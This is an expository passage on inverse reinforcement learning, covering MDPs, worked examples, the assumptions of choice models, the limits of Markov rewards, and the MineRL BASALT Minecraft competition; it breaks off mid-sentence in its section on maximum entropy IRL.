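# Inferring a reward function from human behaviour when the task has no clear measure of success

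## What it means to infer an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. An IRL method takes a record of behaviour and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, with larger numbers for whatever the person seems to want more. Researchers have applied IRL to drivers, pedestrians, helicopter pilots and animals. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which a team fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on the inferred preferences improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

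Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the problem of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with a reward function and learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high total reward.

### The forward problem

Both problems usually start from the same description of a task, a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function and a discount factor.

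In a simple example, a person browsing a very small website is always in one of two states, on a list of search results (L) or on a page (P). On L the person can open a page or keep scrolling. On P the person can keep reading or go back to the list. Each action here has a certain outcome, though in many tasks an action can lead to different states with different probabilities. The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. In the model, someone who has gone back to the list five times is in the same position as someone who has just arrived.

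A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. This person's policy is as follows.

| State | Action | Probability | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (results list) | open a page | 0.8 | P |
| L (results list) | keep scrolling | 0.2 | L |
| P (page) | keep reading | 0.6 | P |
| P (page) | go back | 0.4 | L |

The example still lacks a reward function. Suppose, purely to have something to calculate with, that each choice to keep reading is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. Opening a page then earns nothing at the time, but it makes reading possible on the next step, so a sensible measure of success has to count later rewards too. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. In the example γ is 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its face value.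 Writing $r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward at step $t$, the total discounted reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

Because γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even if the browsing never ends. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The person chooses partly at random, so the total differs from one session to the next. The value function averages over that randomness. For a policy π, it is the total discounted reward to expect from a given state onwards:

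$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Nobody has to simulate thousands of sessions to find it. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next action plus 0.9 times the expected value of the state it leads to, and for two states that makes two equations:

$$V(L) = 0.8 \times 0.9\,V(P) + 0.2 \times 0.9\,V(L)$$

$$V(P) = 0.6 \times \big(1 + 0.9\,V(P)\big) + 0.4 \times 0.9\,V(L)$$

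Solving them gives about 4.17 for the page and 3.66 for the list. The page is worth more because reading can begin there at once.

Solving the forward problem means finding the policy with the highest value. This is easy with the invented reward, where the best policy is to open a page immediately and read for ever, which makes P worth 10 and L worth 9. Larger tasks need a lot of computation, but the problem has the same form.

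### Turning the problem round

Now the reward function is unknown, but everything else stays the same. An observer has the website and a log of the person's clicks, and wants to infer the missing reward values.

Russell (1998) put this problem to machine-learning researchers in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. In his formulation, which Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) quote in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, the observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, along with a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set the problem in an MDP and gave three algorithms for it. Two require the agent's entire policy. The third, which they call more realistic, uses a finite set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences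 of states and actions.

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal. People make mistakes, so this assumption has caused a good deal of trouble since. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem more loosely, as finding the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations, given an MDP without its reward function. Deciding which reward function explains the demonstrations best requires an assumption about how a person's objective produces their actions.

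*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates the problem of inferring a reward function from the statistical problem of estimating a policy. Counting is enough to estimate the policy. If the log contains 1,000 visits to L and the person opened a page on 800 of them, the estimated probability of opening is 0.8, and the estimate approaches the true probability as the log grows. Counting also recovers the transition probabilities, provided the person tries every action in every state often enough. But even a perfect estimate of the policy does not identify the reward function, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

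Kalman (1964) asked this question in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, long before it had its current name. The paper is about control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other physical systems. In control theory, reinforcement learning's policy is called a control law, and its reward function is called a performance index. Kalman wanted to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. He gave a complete analysis for a narrow class of cases: a linear system with constant coefficients, one control variable, directly measurable states and quadratic losses.

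Kalman's question concerned control laws in general. Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied it to human operators in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They asked what criteria a person at the controls is optimising, if that person is performing optimally. They asked because control theory started from a performance index, and engineers found it very difficult to define optimal performance, a problem familiar to anyone who has tried to write a reward function. In practice, engineers tried one index after another until the resulting system looked good, and two engineers quoted in the report admitted that "the real criterion of performance is judgment".

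Their own calculations were inconclusive, but they describe an earlier study by Leonard that shows why the question is worth asking. Leonard compared mathematical models of human operators with the lowest mean square tracking error that such models could reach. The models came close to the minimum except in controlling the ailerons of a simulated F-80 aircraft, where the subject had kept only loose control of the ailerons and concentrated on pitch. An experimenter who assumed that everybody was minimising tracking error would have blamed poor flying, but it seems more likely that the subject had a different objective.

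Economists approached the problem through revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly connect this practice to IRL. According to Cao and colleagues, economists in the 1970s began with static problems, in which each action has an immediate outcome, and moved on to dynamic ones, such as a firm's demand for labour over time. A branch of econometrics called dynamic discrete choice grew out of this work. Rawat and Rust show that dynamic discrete choice and IRL use nearly the same mathematics, although they originated independently.

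### Copying a person and knowing what the person wants

People want the reward function for two quite different reasons, and a method that serves one may be useless for the other.

One answer is to imitate the behaviour, which need not involve a reward function. A company may want a program that does what a skilled person does in the same setting. Osa and colleagues distinguish behavioural cloning, which replicates behaviour directly, from methods that learn the objective behind it. Their best-known early example of cloning is ALVINN, a driving system from 1988 in which a small neural network learned to map camera images to steering actions without inferring the driver's objective.

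Imitation methods sometimes use IRL as an intermediate step, and they can succeed even if the inferred reward is wrong. On the same two-page site, a program that opens pages with probability 0.8 and keeps reading with probability 0.6 will collect the same expected total reward as the person under *every* reward function, including the person's real one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves an approximate version of this for a practical algorithm. The algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function.

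The other reason to infer an objective is to act well on the person's behalf in a setting where they have not yet acted. Suppose the website starts printing a summary of each page on the results list. The policy table is now little help. If the person opened pages to get information, the summaries may be enough and they may stay on L, but if they like reading at length, the summaries change nothing. An assistant should behave differently in these two cases, and it needs to know the objective to tell them apart.

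According to Arora and Doshi, Russell argued that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does, since even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" with an imitation method whose implicit reward depended on how the ant's body moved during training. When they disabled two of its legs, the ant failed completely. It could learn a new crawling gait when the reward was inferred by a method designed to separate the goal from the body's movements. This is one experiment on a simulated body, with a goal far simpler than most human ones, but it shows that a reward can be good enough for imitation and still misrepresent the goal.

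The economists have always been interested mainly in how people would behave in new settings. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so past behaviour doesn't directly show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe work in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. There is no close precedent to check that prediction against, so it depends heavily on the inferred preferences being right.

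*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) formalises the same need. An agent performs a series of tasks for a person, who demonstrates the desired behaviour each time the agent surprises them by doing worse than they would have. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low. An agent that has only memorised the earlier demonstrations has no basis for choosing what to do when the task changes.

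Only acting in a new setting requires the true objective. Skalse and Abate write that whether the inferred preferences match the demonstrator's intentions does not fundamentally matter for imitation, but is crucial for understanding a person. Good imitation is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned what somebody wants. An assistant that books, searches or drafts for its user will keep meeting new settings, so it needs to infer the user's true objective.

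### What makes a task open-ended

A task is open-ended when nobody can list its possible goals beforehand and there is no agreed test of success. Chess is close to the opposite. In Rawat and Rust's example, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and any two observers who know the rules will agree on the score. A program can therefore play any number of games against itself and learn from the results. An individual player may want something besides winning, such as a close game with a child, but the game still has a fixed measure of success.

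When the reward is this clear, observers can use behaviour to infer people's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Given that reward and some further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, observers can infer what players believe about their chances from where they choose to serve.

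Many tasks are harder to specify than chess but are not open-ended. It is not obvious how to write a reward function for cleaning a table, but people who look at the table afterwards will mostly agree on whether it is clean. For merging onto a motorway, Arora and Doshi consider a reward of +1 for any action that brings the merging car's speed closer to that of the traffic, and −1 for any action that does the opposite. They point out that this leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to keep adjusting the reward. The goal is hard to write down, even though everybody knows roughly what a successful merge is.

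Suppose somebody sits down at eight o'clock to compare hotels online, gets interested in the history of the town, reads half an article about its harbour, and ends up watching a film about shipwrecks. No list of candidate goals written at eight would have included the shipwrecks, and the person could not have supplied that goal either. There is also no final score, only the person's feeling that the evening went well or was wasted, which may change by the next morning. Browsing is not always like this. Someone who looks up the time of a train has one goal, and meets it by finding the time in the timetable. The evening is open-ended because it has no such goal.

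Writing a poem is open-ended in much the same way, with the added difficulty that an observer usually sees only the finished work. A program can verify that a sonnet has fourteen lines and rhymes in the right places, but plenty of bad sonnets would pass these checks. Experienced readers disagree about which sonnets are good, and a poet may discover what a poem is about only after writing half of it, and then have to revise the earlier lines.

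In the two-page example, a reward function is just four numbers, one for each action in each state. For the evening or the poem, an observer must decide what the states and actions are, and which of their properties a person might care about, before assigning any numbers.

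## Describing an open-ended task so that an objective can be inferred

An algorithm needs a task description that covers more than the states and actions, which Skalse and Abate say an observer generally has to take as known. For the evening that went from hotels to shipwrecks, the observer also has to decide when the session ended and what the reward may depend on. These decisions limit which objectives an algorithm can find, and they are all harder to make when the task is open-ended.

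### What counts as a state

The page on the screen is an adequate state for a web session when someone is looking up a train time, because the page either shows the time or doesn't. It is inadequate when someone is reading about a harbour out of curiosity, because nothing on the screen changes as they learn. A second visit to the article is worth much less to them than the first, but if the state is only the page, the reward function has to give both visits the same number. As a result, a person who read the article closely and then had no more use for it looks like someone with a lukewarm interest in harbours.

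The usual fix is to expand the state, for example by adding a record of which pages the person has already read as a rough proxy for what they know. The number of states then grows quickly. Twenty pages allow 2²⁰ different reading records, about a million, so a model that had 20 states now has about 21 million, and hardly any of them will ever appear in a log. The record is also a poor guide to knowledge, since people skim, forget, and sometimes already knew what a page says.

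Changing goals cause a similar problem. At eight o'clock the person wanted a hotel, and by nine they wanted to know about the harbour. A single reward function over pages, fitted to the whole evening, wrongly describes someone who wanted both in fixed proportions throughout. The observer could add the current goal to the state as a hidden variable, but this requires a list of possible goals, which nobody has.

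### What else the person could have done

A choice reveals a preference only in comparison with the options the person passed over. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when the observer is wrong about the choice set, which is the set of options the person chose from. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, plainer pack that contains more peanuts. An observer who assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

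Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose the shopper is either thrifty, so that the plain pack is worth 2 and the flashy one 0, or showy, with the values reversed. The observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. Like many researchers, Freedman and colleagues assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

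$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

$C$ is the choice set, $r_\theta(c)$ is the value of option $c$ under a candidate reward function $\theta$, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1 and both packs in $C$, a thrifty shopper buys the flashy pack with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12, and a showy shopper buys it with probability 0.88. Seeing one purchase of the flashy pack therefore raises the observer's confidence that the shopper is showy from 50 to 88 per cent.

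If the shopper saw only the flashy pack, $C$ has one member, both kinds of shopper buy that pack with probability 1, and the observer should have stayed at 50 per cent. The error grows with each such purchase. After ten, the observer's odds on a showy shopper are e²⁰ to 1, or nearly 500 million to one, although the purchases contain no information about which kind of shopper made them.

The opposite mistake is to leave out an option that the person had. If the shopper compared both packs but the observer doesn't know that the plain one exists, the observer stays at 50 per cent and misses a real preference. With only two options, this mistake loses information without creating a false belief. In simulations with larger choice sets, however, Freedman and colleagues found that omitting options made the observer overconfident on average.

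Those simulations used four small grids with patches of lava and a goal square. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own choice set, and a simulated robot inferred how the person felt about lava and about each extra step. The robot then acted on what it had inferred, and the researchers measured how much true reward it lost by assuming the wrong choice set. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, but the average depended on the kind. When the robot assumed too many options but the best path was open to the person, it did very slightly better on average than with the correct set. When the best path was not open to the person, and the person's actual set and the robot's assumed set each contained paths missing from the other, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7.

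In the worst of these cases, the person demonstrated the worst path among the options the robot assumed they had. The person had picked the least bad of some very poor options, but the robot concluded that they were seeking out lava and long walks when they were trying to avoid both.

Another of their simulated people considered only paths that end at the goal, and in that grid every such path crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person could have avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, so it again inferred the wrong reward. Someone determined to finish a piece of work may rule out stopping in the same way.

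Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But too large a set can also cause mistakes, as it did in the peanut example. The advice is weaker for web browsing, because a person could in principle have opened billions of pages but probably considered about ten. A record of what the screen displayed would narrow the set, though it can't show what the person noticed.

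### Where an episode ends

Many standard test tasks reveal the goal through how they end. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, observe that in many Atari games a player who does the wrong thing gets stuck or dies, so programs driven purely by curiosity, with no reward signal, tend to score well. They also cite an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in which a constant reward for every step survived produced about a third of the expert's score. On such tasks, a method for inferring objectives can look better than it is because the environment supplies part of the objective.

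A person may close the laptop and end a web session because they are satisfied, bored or tired, and the last line of the log is the same in each case.

When a task has a measure of success, the observer can separate the sessions that worked from those that failed and look for what the person did differently. A lost game of chess, for example, shows that some of the loser's moves were mistakes. Without such a measure, the observer has to use the person's behaviour to infer both what they wanted and how well they pursued it. The same clicks in the log could come from someone for whom the film about shipwrecks was the best part of the evening, or from someone who wanted an early night but lacked the willpower.

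The observer must also choose a discount factor γ, which represents how far ahead the person was looking. Suppose that somebody clicks through ten dull pages, each with a reward of −1, to reach an article they want. If γ is 0.9, this makes sense only if the article is worth at least 18.7 to them, but if γ is 0.99, 10.6 is enough. The estimate therefore depends heavily on γ, and an open-ended session has no deadline or final score from which to work γ out. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that even a mild error in the discount factor, or in the assumed probabilities of moving between states, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

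### What the reward may depend on

The simplest form of reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state or action:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

The observer chooses the features $\phi$, and the algorithm finds the weights $w$. With only a handful of weights to find, a few demonstrations may be enough. But the reward can't reflect anything the observer left out. If no feature measures how interesting a page is, the algorithm will attribute the person's interest to something it can measure, such as the page's length.

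A neural network can learn its own features directly from raw text or images. It can represent far more objectives than a short weighted sum can, but it needs far more data to identify one, and it may learn any difference that happens to separate the examples.

Both forms usually assign a reward to one state and action at a time, and some ordinary goals don't fit that pattern. Suppose somebody is writing a letter that contains the words "colour" and "grey". Either British or American spelling is fine throughout, but a mixture is wrong. The state is the word the writer has reached, and the action is the spelling they choose. The rewards for spelling the first and second words the British way are $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the rewards for the American way are $a_1$ and $a_2$. The four possible letters score as follows.

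| Letter | Total reward |
|---|---|
| colour, grey | $b_1 + b_2$ |
| color, gray | $a_1 + a_2$ |
| colour, gray | $b_1 + a_2$ |
| color, grey | $a_1 + b_2$ |

The two consistent letters together score $a_1 + a_2 + b_1 + b_2$, and so do the two mixed letters. So the mixed letters can't both score below both of the consistent ones, whatever the four numbers are. A neural network doesn't change this, because it would only be another way of computing the four numbers. Discounting doesn't either, because it multiplies both of the second word's rewards by the same γ.

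Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that under several definitions of a task, there are goals that no Markov reward function can express. One of their examples is crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the current square, no reward function ranks the four acceptable policies above all the others. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments and checked whether any reward function would make exactly those policies the best. In nearly every setting, no reward function did so for some of the sets, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. This is discouraging for creative work, where a good sonnet and a good limerick have little in common. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines other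 classes of goals that this form of reward can fail to express, including those with several objectives and those in which the person cares about risk.

A reward that depends on the whole history can penalise a change of spelling, or give less for an article that the person has already read. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Twenty steps with two possible actions each allow over a million histories, and a log will contain almost none of them. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

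A compromise is to remember only a little of the past. For the letter, it is enough to remember which spelling the writer used first. In *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) have an algorithm learn what to remember. It builds a finite-state automaton, a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them, and then infers a reward for each combination of memory state and observation. They tested it in a simulated office where, for example, reaching the desk earns a reward only after the agent has fetched coffee. The algorithm learned all four tasks that involved a sequence, whereas two standard methods could learn to reach a single location but failed all four.

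However, the researchers gave it optimal demonstrations and labels for the places that mattered, such as the coffee machine and the office. Nobody could have labelled the important pages of the shipwreck evening beforehand. Rewards written as programs can also store selected facts about the past, but someone or something still has to propose which ones.

### Minecraft tasks described only in words

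MineRL BASALT is a competition that set out to test what programs can do when nobody supplies a reward function. It uses Minecraft, a game in which players explore a landscape of blocks and build with them. The 2021 proposal describes four tasks in plain English:

- find a naturally formed cave;
- create a waterfall and take a scenic photograph of it;
- build an animal pen beside a village house and lead a pair of animals into it;
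- build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent throws a snowball to mark the moment of the photograph.

The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task, which captured the screen and the player's actions 20 times a second. Entrants could use any training method. Human judges read the task description, watched videos of two agents and picked the one that had done better. TrueSkill, a rating system originally for ranking game players, turned these comparisons into scores.

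*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 300 people registered and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. The winning team combined navigation learned from the demonstrations with hand-written routines and an image classifier, for which people labelled about 82,000 images. The runner-up trained on the demonstrations alone, using an IRL method called IQ-Learn. No team made much progress on the house-building task. Even finding a cave, which the organisers had meant to be easy, was hard, and the best agents succeeded far less often than people do.

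The third-placed team trained a neural network to predict which of two video clips was better. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time on all four tasks, but training an agent on its output brought no visible improvement, and the team left the network out of their entry. For lack of time, they had generated the training preferences automatically, always ranking clips of people above clips of agents, agents above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. A network can do well on such comparisons by learning to recognise human play, without learning much about the task itself, such as making a waterfall. The team suspected that their examples carried too little information about the task, and thought that real human judgements would probably have helped.

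Having no reward function also made it hard for entrants to judge whether a change had improved their agent, Shah and colleagues report in the retrospective. The public leaderboard was supposed to help, but it used too few human comparisons, and the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's.

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) turned the material from the competitions into a permanent dataset. It contains 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, totalling 361 hours and 26 million image-action pairs. It also has 3,049 comparisons by human judges, covering 17 agents, two of which were human experts. The number of training examples depends on the form of the reward, with 26 million for a reward on single frames and 13,128 episodes for a reward on whole histories. Only 778 of those episodes show somebody building a house.

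In the dataset, Milani and colleagues count a demonstration as successful if the player chose to end the episode and did not die or run out of time. By that measure 95 per cent succeeded, but it does not assess whether the waterfall was worth photographing. They also propose simple features for tracking an agent's progress, such as counting right mouse clicks as a rough estimate of blocks placed. People building a house clicked about 180 times. They warn against training agents to maximise these numbers, which an agent could easily do without building anything that looks like a house.

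The judges put both human experts far ahead of every program. The best program, GoUp, made waterfalls about as reliably as people did, but it chose poor locations and took poor photographs.

### Where agents stand in 2025 and 2026

Agents have improved quickly on Minecraft tasks that a program can check. *GROW* (2026) reports average success rates of 59.6 per cent on embodied tasks, 68.4 per cent on tasks that use the game's menus and 49.0 per cent on combat, across more than 800 tasks. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.0 per cent on one collection of short tasks and 37.4 per cent on another. Both teams used reinforcement learning, and Tang and colleagues took the reward from the game, which can detect that an agent has crafted an item. They still had to train a separate model to judge when each subtask was finished, because an agent may stop before the job is done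 or carry on too long and undo it.

Checking a building is harder. In *VoyagerVision* (2025), an agent tried to build five simple structures ten times each. Its AI critic counted 20 successes, but a manual check confirmed only 18. Both errors were on the same structure, where the critic counted four successes instead of two.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns to the four BASALT tasks with a system called Mirror. One part of Mirror is a video model that generates a short video of what a person would do next. It was trained on recordings of people playing Minecraft and then on the BASALT demonstrations. A second part learns by trial and error which keys and mouse movements make the game follow the generated video. The main version of Mirror is trained without the players' key presses, but in another version the second part is trained on them. The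 comparison below also includes two Minecraft models from 2025, OpenHA and JARVIS-VLA.

| Task | Mirror | Mirror with recorded key presses | OpenHA | JARVIS-VLA | GoUp | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 82% | 91% | 45% | 36% | 36% | 95% |
| Make a waterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Build an animal pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| Build a village house | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

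GoUp used action sequences that its designers wrote in advance for the last three tasks, so its 91 per cent for houses reflects its designers' knowledge. No learned method in the comparison ever built the pen or the house. One earlier competition entry, which Ryu and colleagues describe as an IRL method based on IQ-Learn, found a cave 27 per cent of the time and failed the other three tasks. Mirror did much better on caves and waterfalls without inferring a reward function, so its success, like that of any imitation method, is weak evidence about what the players wanted.

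The percentages also measure something narrower than the original tasks. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that BASALT normally relies on human comparisons, but Ryu and colleagues replaced them with objective criteria so that they could judge every method the same way. In the waterfall task, the agent is instructed to make a beautiful waterfall and take an aesthetic picture of it, but an attempt counts as a success if the agent empties the bucket and the waterfall is in view in the final frame.

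## Modelling how goals produce actions, and computing a reward

To infer reward values from a log of clicks and a list of features, the observer also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward function leads to their actions. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms assume that the person chooses optimally, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximises causal entropy.

All three models depend on what an action is worth once its consequences count. The optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from then on:

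$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In the earlier example of the two-page website, the invented reward is 1 for each choice to keep reading and 0 for everything else. On the results list, opening a page is worth 9 and scrolling is worth 8.1. The difference is only 0.9 because a person who scrolls can still open a page one step later. On the page, reading is worth 10 and going back is worth 8.1.

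### Three models of choice

An optimal person takes only actions with the highest value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ Q^*(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

This model assumes that the person never makes mistakes. The person in the log scrolls on a fifth of their visits to the list, so the model can fit the log only if scrolling and opening are exactly equally good. The same would be true if they had scrolled just once in a thousand visits, by accident. An optimal person can split their choices between equally good actions in any proportion, so the 80–20 split gives no further information about the reward.

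A Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes, but makes expensive ones less often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

This is the formula from the peanut example, with action values in place of pack values. With two actions and β = 1, a person chooses the worse action about 29 per cent of the time if its value is 0.9 lower, and less than 1 per cent of the time if its value is 5 lower. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows their choices approach optimal.

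The third model changes what the person is maximising. They want reward, but they also get a bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the choice, which is zero if the person always does the same thing and highest if every action is equally likely. The weight α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for this objective again has an exponential form:

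$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a')/\alpha}}, \qquad Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\alpha \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha}\right]$$

The last two models differ in whether people account for their own future mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational person may make a mistake now but values each action as if they will act perfectly afterwards, while a person who maximises causal entropy allows for their own later randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. Someone who knows they may miss a connection has a reason to take the direct train, even if a perfect traveller would take the faster route.

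For the invented reward, the models make these predictions:

| Model | Opens a page from the list | Keeps reading on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100% | 100% |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 71% | 87% |
| Maximum causal entropy, α = 1 | 67% | 84% |
| The person in the log | 80% | 60% |

None of them matches the log, as expected with a made-up reward. Fitting means changing the reward until the predictions come close to the log. This works for the last two models because they give every action a positive probability, so no log is impossible, and because small changes in the reward cause small changes in the predictions. An algorithm can therefore improve the reward a little at a time. Under optimal choice, as Cao and colleagues observe, the person typically uses a single action in each state, and as the reward changes, that action stays the same for a while and then switches abruptly.

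### Ng and Russell's linear program

The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the agent chooses optimally, and it gives each state its own reward, $R(s)$. The observer knows the whole policy π and all the transition probabilities. For a fixed policy, the value of each state is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The requirement that each observed action be at least as good as every alternative is therefore a set of linear inequalities in those rewards, which standard software can solve.

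A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them. To get a more useful answer, Ng and Russell look for rewards that put the observed action as far ahead of the next best as possible, with a penalty λ on the total size of the rewards:

$$\max_R \ \sum_s \min_{a \neq \pi(s)} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{s' \mid s,\pi(s)}[V^\pi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \mid s,a}[V^\pi(s')]\Big) - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

Every difference in the large brackets must be at least zero, and every reward must lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$.

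Suppose somebody on the two-page site always opens the page and keeps reading. In both states the difference is $R(P) - R(L)$, so the inequalities require only that the page's reward be at least as high as the list's. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and λ = 1, the program returns 1 for the page and −1 for the list. With λ = 3, it returns 0 for both. The clicks are the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of λ determines whether the inferred reward favours reading.

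The program does worse with the person in the log, who sometimes scrolls and sometimes goes back. If all four actions are optimal, the page and the list must have equal rewards, and the penalty then pushes both to zero. In lecture notes on IRL, Martin points out that people do not always solve a problem the same way, and even one person is not always consistent. A method that treats every action as optimal cannot handle this well.

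The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell's third algorithm, which works from demonstrations, replaces the list of rewards with a weighted sum of features. The algorithm estimates values by averaging over sampled trajectories, so it does not need a table of transition probabilities, but the observer still needs a way to generate trajectories for the other policies being compared.

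### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng, whose algorithm aims only to perform as well as the person, start from the discounted total of each feature that a policy π can expect to collect:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature totals, $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with equal totals therefore have the same value under every choice of weights.

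1. Average the person's feature totals over the demonstrations, and compute the totals for an arbitrary first policy.
2. Find the weights under which the person beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, compute its totals and go back to step 2.

At the end, the observer can pick a policy by inspection or mix several, choosing one at random at the start of each episode. Abbeel and Ng prove that the mixture's total reward falls short of the person's by at most about ε if the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features and the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1. If the features leave out part of what the person cares about, this limit rises in proportion to the largest amount left out in any state.

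The proof also gives a number of demonstrations that is enough. With ten features, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total, about 12,000 demonstrations give 95 per cent confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and a real task may need far fewer.

Equal totals do not imply similar behaviour. Suppose the only feature is choosing to keep reading. Starting from the list, the person in the log has an expected total of 3.66. A policy that never reads scores 0, and one that opens a page and reads for ever scores 9. If the algorithm starts with the policy that never reads, it next finds the one that reads for ever. A mixture that reads for ever in 41 per cent of sessions and never reads in the other 59 per cent matches the person's total, but the person reads for a bit and then goes back, which neither policy ever does. The weights are no more informative, because step 2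 may give reading a positive weight in one round and a negative weight in the next, depending on which policies the algorithm has found so far.

### Maximum entropy, and fitting the two-page example

Many mixtures match the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng give no principle for choosing one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. Among all probability distributions over whole paths that match the observed feature counts, they choose the most spread out, so that the model has no preferences beyond those the counts require. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

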